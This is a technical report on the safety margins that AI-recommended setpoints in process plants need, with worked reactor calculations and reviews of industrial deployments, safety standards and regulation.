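The engineer also has to estimate the standard deviation from data. With ten independent measurements, the 95% upper confidence limit for the true value is 1.65 times the estimate, so a cautious engineer would use k = 3.8. With a hundred, k falls to 2.6. Readings taken a second apart are far from independent, because the temperature has hardly had time to change.

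*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) handles finite data by counting how many sample runs stay within all the limits. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 formula turns this count into a lower bound, with a stated confidence, on the true probability of staying within them. The method then adjusts the back-offs until the bound reaches the target. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs stay within the limits, an engineer needs 299 runs without a violation.

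An optimizer that experiments on the running plant needs a wider margin because each trial deliberately changes the settings. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* distinguishes constrained Bayesian optimization, where only the final setting must respect the limits, from safe Bayesian optimization, where every trial must respect them with high probability. It cites a study in which safe Bayesian optimization reduced violations by about 80% when tuning an isotope separation process.

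*Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) calculates how far such trials must stay from the limits. With these margins, called back-offs, an experimental search explored the allowed region without violating the limits. Without them, the same search repeatedly broke the limits on one of the test problems. The search with back-offs could also get stuck before reaching the optimum, once the noise and the back-offs left it no room to move.

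### What a smaller spread is worth

Reducing variation can raise output as well as make it more consistent. If better control halves the standard deviation from 2 degrees to 1, the back-off for a 1% chance of exceeding the limit falls from 4.7 to 2.3 degrees, and the plant can run 2.3 degrees closer to its limit. If each degree adds half a percent to output, output rises by about 1.2%. Parameter design can achieve the same gain without a better controller if it finds settings that pass less of the noise on to the temperature.

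The choice of controller has the same effect. Liu and colleagues also tested a tracking controller, which steers the process towards a fixed target. The temperature's standard deviation was 1.4 degrees with this controller and 0.8 with the economic one, which minimizes cost directly. The tracking controller therefore needed a larger back-off (4.3 degrees against 2.5) and had a higher loss (0.87% against 0.50%). When Liu and colleagues raised the temperature limit from 500 to 600 kelvin, the tracking controller had the lower loss, at 0.77% against 1.17%. An engineer has to calculate the spread for each controller at the operating point being considered.

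Ahmed and colleagues measured ARRTOC's large profit gains, mentioned earlier, against an optimizer that ignores how well the controllers can hold its settings. Their baseline is therefore a plant that often misses its nominal optimum. A plant whose engineers already keep sensible back-offs has less to gain from ARRTOC.

Running closer to the limit also leaves less protection against anything the standard deviation doesn't include. If the thermometer from the earlier example drifts by 1 degree, the chance of a violation rises to 9% in the plant with the smaller spread and to 3.4% in the other.

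### More demands on the shutdown system

Beyond the operating limit, most hazardous processes have a trip point, where an automatic system shuts the process down. According to the table above, moving the average from four standard deviations below the trip point to three raises the chance of exceeding it about 43-fold, from 0.0032% to 0.135%.

Suppose the temperature is normally distributed and takes one independent value every hour. If its mean is four standard deviations below the trip point, it reaches the trip point about 0.28 times a year. If the margin shrinks to three standard deviations, it does so about 12 times a year, and an alarm set one standard deviation below the trip point activates about 200 times a year instead of 12.

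The international standard for these shutdown systems in the process industry is IEC 61511. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), sets requirements for their design, installation, operation and maintenance. The standard's basic unit is the safety instrumented function, which typically consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a valve that together bring the process to a safe state. A demand is an event that requires the function to act, and the demand rate is the number of such events per year. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, explain how the standard uses it. A function is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year and in high-demand mode if they are more frequent. (A third mode covers functions that keep the process safe continuously.)

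If the function is the only protection, then

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The standard groups failure probabilities into safety integrity levels (SIL). At SIL 2, a function fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands, and at SIL 3 between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. Lundteigen and colleagues work through a gas flare system in which a mechanical device backs up the safety function. The function may fail once in 200 demands (SIL 2) if there are two demands a year, but only once in 2,000 (SIL 3) if there are 20. Meeting the stricter limit with the same equipment would require 36 tests a year instead of about four. If the tolerable accident rate were also ten times lower, the function would need 359 tests a year, which they consider unrealistic, partly because testing wears out the equipment.

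In the example with hourly temperatures, reducing the margin from four to three standard deviations moves the safety function from low-demand to high-demand mode. For a SIL 2 function, that change alone adds a hardware requirement that the function keep working after one component fails.

The accident rate rises by less than a factor of 43, because each breakdown of the function can cause at most one accident before somebody notices it. Suppose the function fails once in 100 demands on average and engineers test it once a year. The formula gives an accident every 360 years at four standard deviations and every eight or nine years at three. But a function with that failure probability and test interval breaks down only about once in 50 years, so the real rate at three standard deviations is at most one accident in 50 years, about seven times the original rate. For high-demand functions, the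 standard also permits a measure based on breakdowns per hour, which doesn't depend on the demand rate. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that the standard gives no guidance on which measure to choose.

Extrapolating a normal curve to four standard deviations is also risky. With the heavy-tailed distribution described earlier, the same move only doubles the number of demands, but the starting number is 27 a year. Many real demands don't come from everyday scatter. If a cooling pump fails and the temperature rises by 1 degree a minute, operators have 2.3 minutes less to react when the plant runs 2.3 degrees closer to the trip point, however precise its normal control is. Before accepting a setting closer to a trip point, engineers should compare the expected demand rate with the plant's shutdown records and with the rate the safety system's designers assumed.

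### Approving a region instead of a point

Drug regulators allow for variation from the start. *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017), the European Medicines Agency's edition of an international guideline, lets a manufacturer propose a design space, a region of process settings and material properties in which it has shown that the product meets its quality requirements. Once the regulator has approved the region, moving within it doesn't count as a change, but moving outside it normally starts a new approval procedure.

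A design space suits a learned optimizer, which can adjust the settings within that space without new approval each time. The design space also shifts attention from the best point to the settings around it. *QbD-Based Design Space Development for Honey-Containing Traditional Chinese Medicine Tablets* uses a machine-learning model to predict the hardness, crumbling and disintegration time of tablets over a grid of four variables, and keeps the whole region where the predictions meet the requirements.

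The main weakness is that a region can satisfy the rule on average and still produce many bad batches. Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010), by the GlaxoSmithKline statistician John Peterson, warns that design spaces are too large if manufacturers draw them where average results meet the specifications. At the edge of such a region, the average lies on a specification, so half the batches fail, and three quarters fail at a corner where two independent specifications meet.

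Peterson recommends calculating the probability that a batch meets all the specifications at once, and including only settings where this probability is high enough. In his example, a chemical synthesis with four settings and four quality requirements, even the best settings had only a 60–70% chance of success. According to a further analysis, a larger experiment and 30% less process variation would raise this to 95% or more, so part of the shortfall came from uncertainty about the model. *Development of a Robust Control Strategy for Fixed-Dose Combination Bilayer Tablets* takes a similar approach, using 10,000 simulations and an acceptable limit of 1% to set the boundary.

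The guideline doesn't prescribe such a calculation. *Working within the Design Space* observes that the guideline seems to leave the exact meaning of the region to the applicant, so two approved design spaces may offer very different levels of assurance. Manufacturers don't have to find the edge of failure, beyond which the product no longer meets its requirements. They may develop the region on small equipment if they justify using it for full-scale production. EMA's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025) adds that they don't need to run full-scale qualification batches at its outer limits if they explored the region sufficiently during development. It also says that a set of acceptable ranges, each found by varying one factor alone, isn't a design space, because the factors may interact.

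These rules work reasonably well when people run a process near the middle of the approved region. An optimizer that maximizes output will often recommend a setting in a corner, where the manufacturer may have the least full-scale data, so it also needs to keep a margin from the edges of the design space. An article in BioPharm International recommends checking that the set point has enough margin to keep out-of-specification results below 100 per million, or about 3.7 standard deviations for a single limit and normal noise.

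### An acceptance test for a recommended setting

The following test combines these calculations. The reactor and all its figures are invented.

A learned optimizer recommends a coolant temperature and a feed rate. Its surrogate predicts that these settings will produce a peak reactor temperature of 187.0 °C. The operating limit is 190 °C, and the shutdown system trips at 194 °C. The company accepts a 1% chance of exceeding the operating limit. Near this setting, each additional degree of peak temperature raises output by 0.4%.

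The engineer first perturbs each factor in the surrogate by one standard deviation of its normal variation, which she takes from plant records.

| Factor | Normal variation | Change in peak temperature (°C) | Change squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant temperature | 0.5 °C | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Feed rate | 1% | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Feed concentration | 2% | 1.3 | 1.69 |

If the factors vary independently, the transmitted variance is the sum of the last column, 3.94, and the standard deviation is 1.98 °C. (If upward and downward perturbations had very different effects, the response would be curved, and she would need to simulate the combined variation instead.)

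The required back-off is 2.33 × 1.98, or 4.6 °C. The recommended setting leaves only 3.0 °C, which gives a 6.5% chance of exceeding the limit, so she can't accept it as it stands.

For now, she widens the margin by lowering the coolant temperature by 0.7 °C, which reduces the predicted peak to 185.4 °C and output by about 0.6%. A blending tank that halved the variation in feed concentration would cut the required margin to 3.8 °C and recover half of the lost output.

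She then runs confirmation trials on the reactor, first at the new setting, then with all three factors one standard deviation towards the cold side, and finally with all three one standard deviation towards the hot side. She changes the factors together because changing them one at a time can't reveal interactions, and she leaves the hot side until last because it is the most dangerous. The surrogate predicts peaks of 185.4, 182.0 and 188.8 °C. The measured peaks, averaged over repeated runs, are 186.1, 182.7 and 189.5 °C.

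All three are 0.7 °C above the prediction, so the surrogate predicts the sensitivity correctly but underestimates the level, as she would expect from the optimizer's curse. The actual chance of exceeding the limit at this setting is about 2.4%. She lowers the coolant temperature by another 0.3 °C, which brings the total loss of output to 0.9%.

If the hot edge had reached 193 °C while the other two trials matched their predictions, a wider margin wouldn't have been enough. The temperature would be rising faster than the surrogate predicts, perhaps because the reaction was beginning to run away. She should then reject the setting, add the new measurements to the surrogate's data and repeat the search. She should also reject it if the back-off reduces output so much that a broader peak elsewhere would be better.

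The last check is the demand rate. If the surrogate's error was also 0.7 °C at the original setting, the real average there was 187.7 °C, or 3.2 standard deviations below the trip point. With one independent value an hour, the process would shut down between six and seven times a year. At the final setting, the average is 4.3 standard deviations below the trip point, so there would be about one shutdown every 15 years if the noise is normally distributed.

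A few trials can check the surrogate's predictions but can't directly confirm a 1% chance of exceeding the operating limit. The engineer should therefore keep counting the values above the limit after the new setting goes into use. In 30 days of hourly values, she should expect about seven, and 15 or more would be strong evidence that the back-off is too small.

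## How AI-driven control is run in working plants

A system that issues new settings every five minutes makes 288 recommendations a day, too many for an engineer to run an acceptance test on each one, so software has to do most of the checking. The companies described below kept their existing control equipment and added the learned system on top of it.

### From a recommendation to a valve

Suppose the optimizer recommends a coolant temperature of 12.4 °C. It sends that number to a controller as a setpoint, or target value, rather than moving the valve itself.

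Software checks the setpoint against fixed rules, such as an allowed range, a maximum change per step and combinations that engineers have ruled out. If the setpoint passes, a conventional controller uses it as the target, measures the coolant temperature every second or so, and adjusts the valve until the reading matches. The shutdown system works independently of the optimizer and shuts the process down at the trip point.

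*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance uses a standard scheme that divides a company's systems into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Local controllers are at level 1, and an optimizer that sends them setpoints would normally be at level 2 or 3. According to the guidance, predictive models are likely to be used mainly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5.

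A fragile setting can pass through all these layers. If the allowed range is 170 to 190 degrees, the check accepts 182.0 however narrow the peak is. The controller helps by reducing the setting error, but it follows a bad setpoint as closely as a good one. The shutdown system prevents dangerous temperatures, but a batch can be ruined at a safe temperature.

The check can itself introduce an error in the settings. If the optimizer recommends a high temperature with a high feed rate, and the check lowers only the temperature, the plant runs at a combination the optimizer never scored. Engineers can avoid this by applying the check's rules during the search, so that the optimizer compares only permitted combinations.

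### Advice and closed-loop control

In an advisory system, the optimizer recommends a setpoint and an operator decides whether to enter it. In closed-loop control, the optimizer sends the setpoint to the controller without operator approval.

An operator may reject a setting that looks too close to a limit, and experienced operators know about cliffs that are missing from the surrogate. Operators who accept the advice may still round the number, enter it late or leave it in place while the process changes. The table shows how this affects the earlier peaks A (height 100, width 0.1 degrees) and B (height 90, width 1 degree). The last row assumes that the best temperature drifts by 0.02 degrees an hour and that the operator corrects the setting once per eight-hour shift.

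| How the plant applies the setting | Average result at A | Average result at B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, setting error of 0.02 degrees | 98.1 | 90.0 |
| Operator rounds to the nearest half degree | 49.5 | 89.1 |
| Operator corrects for drift once a shift | 69.7 | 89.6 |

A closed loop can therefore make a narrow peak worth using if it can detect the drift, but the plant then depends on the loop. If the loop fails at A and operators take over with half-degree settings, the average result drops by half. Such a plant needs a fallback that moves it to a tolerant setting, because freezing the last recommendation would leave it at A without the precision that A requires.

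In a closed loop, problems can also escalate before operators notice them, so CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control.

### Closed-loop cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, but operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. Gamble and Gao (2018) describe the closed-loop system that followed in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

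Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of cooling actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions whose predicted benefit was too uncertain. From the rest, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use that met the operators' safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checked the action against its own constraints. If the AI violated a constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the old rules at any time.

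The uncertainty filter protects against false peaks, where the surrogate has little data, but not against a real, narrow peak that the surrogate predicts accurately. Google also confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings to keep it away from unfamiliar conditions. Some settings inside that range may still be fragile.

Gamble and Gao reported that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. They measured this against the data centres' past performance, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

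A later experiment had a better comparison. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them; here it was rewarded for low energy use. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplied the building controls.

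At one site the AI had 12 actions to choose. They included the temperature setpoint of each chiller (40 to 52 °F), the flow of condenser water (700 to 5,400 gallons a minute) and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. It chose them in four steps every five minutes:

1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations that obeyed 59 constraints on the actions. Each setting could change only in steps that the equipment could carry out.
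2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measurements that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures.
3. It discarded a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions exceeded an upper limit.
4. It usually picked the combination with the lowest energy score, which was the average prediction plus one standard deviation. In 5% of cases, or about 14 times a day, it tried a promising but uncertain one instead.

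The filter in step 3 resembles a back-off. With a limit of 45 °F and an average prediction of 44.6, a combination passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 degrees and fails if it is 0.6. But this standard deviation measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how much the water temperature varies. If all ten networks were trained on data from the same faulty sensor, their predictions can be close together and still wrong.

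The building's control system ran its own safety checks and could modify the AI's actions. If the AI broke a constraint by too much or found no permitted action, the existing rule-based controller took over. The AI could resume only after an operator flipped a switch.

For three months, Luo and colleagues ran each site on alternate days with the AI and with a rule-based controller that engineers had tuned beforehand. They left out the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. At one site, it stayed within the limits about as often as the rule-based controller did.

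These savings were measured in real plants, so they already reflect any setting errors that occurred. But nobody varied the settings on purpose, so the experiment can't show how quickly the savings would shrink with a worse valve or sensor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The survey doesn't count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues say their own core algorithm is similar to the one used there.

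### Two chemical companies in 2026

In November 2026, Evonik described COMPAS, an advisory system that its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno uses at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One application is 1-butene production, where the plant has to use a lot of energy to separate the 1-butene from very similar molecules.

The team first built a physical simulation and checked it against operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. The system recommends an efficient way to run the plant under current conditions while keeping the product within specification. Operators see the recommendation on a dashboard and make the final decision, so they can keep the existing settings if they distrust it.

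Evonik reports that steam use per unit of product fell by around 6% in the first applications and CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8%. It explains that such plants often run with safety margins, which protect product quality but use extra energy. Some of the saving may therefore come from smaller margins, and the steam and CO₂ figures aren't enough to tell whether the old margins were larger than necessary. Counts of off-specification product before and after the change would help answer that, as would trials with small deliberate deviations from the recommended settings.

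Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June after a live proof of concept at the petrochemical company Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The system mainly handles abnormal situations, such as a failing sensor, while the conventional control system keeps running the steady process.

Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that Honeywell keeps the AI separate from the core control system, and that a plant's own experts have to approve each situation and its response before operators can use it. The system can also act in a closed loop, for example by replacing the value from a drifting sensor with a calculated one. That can remove a setting error that ordinary alarms miss, because a drifting reading may stay within its permitted range. But the calculated value comes from a model, and any error in that value becomes a new setting error.

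Honeywell reports that in several pilots, the system predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes ahead. For the earlier reactor, which heats by 1 degree a minute after a cooling failure, that warning gives operators as much time as 5 to 10 degrees of extra margin would. A plant can't simply replace margin with predictions, though, because the system may miss an alarm, while the margin is always there.

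Borouge said in January 2026 that the trial showed the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These figures are projections. Neither company's announcement lists the setpoints the AI controlled at Ruwais, their limits or the fallback, and neither reports a test of tolerance to variation.

### What feedback can't correct

A simple calculation shows how much feedback reduces setting error. Suppose a disturbance would move a temperature by d, the sensor reads n too high, and the controller pushes back with K times the deviation it measures. If y is the true deviation from the setpoint, then

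y = d − K·(y + n)

which gives

y = (d − K·n) / (1 + K)

Strong feedback removes nearly all of a disturbance but passes on nearly all of a sensor error. With K = 19, a disturbance of 2 degrees leaves the process 0.1 degrees off, but a sensor that reads 2 degrees too high leaves it 1.9 degrees too cold.

In Luo and colleagues' cooling plants, for example, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F. The AI, which ran the plant as close as possible to the main sensor's upper limit of 45 °F, learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45 °F.

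That setting works only while the offset lasts. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water 2 °F above the limit until the AI adjusted it. And if the main sensor was the faulty one, the water had been too warm all along.

**Slow measurements.** A plant may measure temperature every second but product purity only in a laboratory. Suppose technicians take a sample every eight hours and need two hours to analyse it. Just before a new result arrives, the latest result is from a sample taken ten hours earlier. If purity wanders randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points after one hour, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time and reaches 0.32 points after ten hours. With a gauge that reports every five minutes, it would reach 0.03 points between readings. To limit the chance of missing the specification to 1%, the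 back-off, or safety margin, must be 0.74 points with the laboratory and 0.07 with the gauge to cover the wandering alone.

Old readings also limit how strongly a controller can react. If it corrects by g times the measured deviation at every step, the deviation dies out for any positive g below 2 when the reading is current. The limit falls to 1 if the reading is one step old and to 0.62 if it is two steps old. Above the limit, the controller keeps correcting deviations it has already corrected, and the swings grow.

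An optimizer may move the process to an operating point where the valve has a stronger effect than it did where the controller was tuned. For example, a controller that corrects half of the error at each step (g = 0.5), using readings two steps old, is stable at the old operating point. If the valve has 1.5 times its usual effect at the new one, the controller effectively corrects 0.75 of the error, and the process starts to oscillate. A surrogate that predicts only steady-state results does not show this loss of stability margin, so engineers have to retune the controller or include its behaviour in the optimizer's search.

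A valve that is already 95% open can add little more cooling. If a warm day requires 10% more, the temperature rises however good the controller is. Luo and colleagues saw smaller savings in hot weather and at high cooling demand, and suggest that the equipment was near its maximum capacity, which left the AI fewer choices. Chillers also lose capacity over months or years as scale and dirt build up, so a setting that the equipment could hold in one season may be unachievable in the next.

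**Near a peak, output alone does not show which way to adjust the process.** A temperature controller heats when its reading is below the setpoint and cools when it is above. But if a controller measures only output, and output at A falls from 100 to 88, the process may be 0.05 degrees too hot or 0.05 degrees too cold. The controller has to make a trial change to determine which.

The cooling plants' rule-based controller rarely changed many of its actions, so networks trained on its records learned to predict energy use well from the weather and cooling demand alone. Because their predictions did not depend on the actions, the networks were useless for choosing between them. Luo and colleagues found the problem by testing how the predictions responded to changes in the actions. In one test, they moved a chiller setpoint half a degree up and down from 42 °F and compared the predicted change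 in energy use with the change that engineers expected. They then gave the networks fewer, better-chosen inputs and trained them only on data from the AI's own more varied actions, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

Those tests come closer to measuring fragility than anything else reported from the four deployments. But they only check whether the surrogate responds correctly to a changed setting, so they don't show whether the plant can tolerate the change.

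Good control makes the shortage of data worse. Near a smooth peak, estimating the slope equally well takes 225 times as many independent records from a plant whose temperature varies by 0.02 degrees as from one whose temperature varies by 0.3 degrees. Estimating the curvature, which determines the loss from setting errors, takes about 50,000 times as many. Engineers can therefore learn almost nothing from a precisely controlled plant's normal operation about what would happen if control became less precise. To find out, they have to vary the settings deliberately, within safe limits.

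### Guidance and law

In December 2025, CISA and its partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. It advises them to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to define thresholds at which a process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises testing a new system away from production first, then monitoring it for drift, because changes to a process can make a model less accurate. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

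This advice limits the damage from a bad recommendation, but it includes no test for fragile settings. Its testing section covers the move from test equipment to realistic hardware and then to production. An engineer could follow all of it without measuring how the plant runs half a degree away from the recommended temperature.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring such a measurement. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately robust and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which describes setting error well. However, the article sets no numerical standard, and it lets providers achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans, which don't make an operating point more tolerant of such errors.

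The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

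The duty may not apply to many plant optimizers. In the 2024 text, the critical infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that saves steam in a chemical plant probably falls outside that category. It could still count as high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a regulated machine.

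### The record of failures

None of the companies behind these four deployments reports a failure traced to a fragile setting. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because most of the accounts are announcements by companies promoting a product or project.

Luo and colleagues give the most candid account, which describes ordinary problems with constraints and sensors. Constraints sometimes contradicted each other, which left the AI with no permitted action. Sensors got stuck at one value, jumped or gave physically impossible readings, and some used different units from the limits they were compared with. Some of these faults were discovered only after the building's control system had disengaged the AI and returned to its rules.

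A fragile setting would also be hard to recognize as the cause of a failure. A plant running on a narrow peak would have disappointing average performance, a few more bad batches or extra shutdowns, and investigators could reasonably blame the sensor, the feedstock or the operator who let the temperature slip. They would be partly right, but the same slip would have done little harm at a more tolerant setting.

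Plant records can distinguish false peaks from sharp ones in the same way that trials do, if they include the settings the plant actually reached. CISA already recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI systems with timestamps. Plants would also need to log those settings and the product quality.
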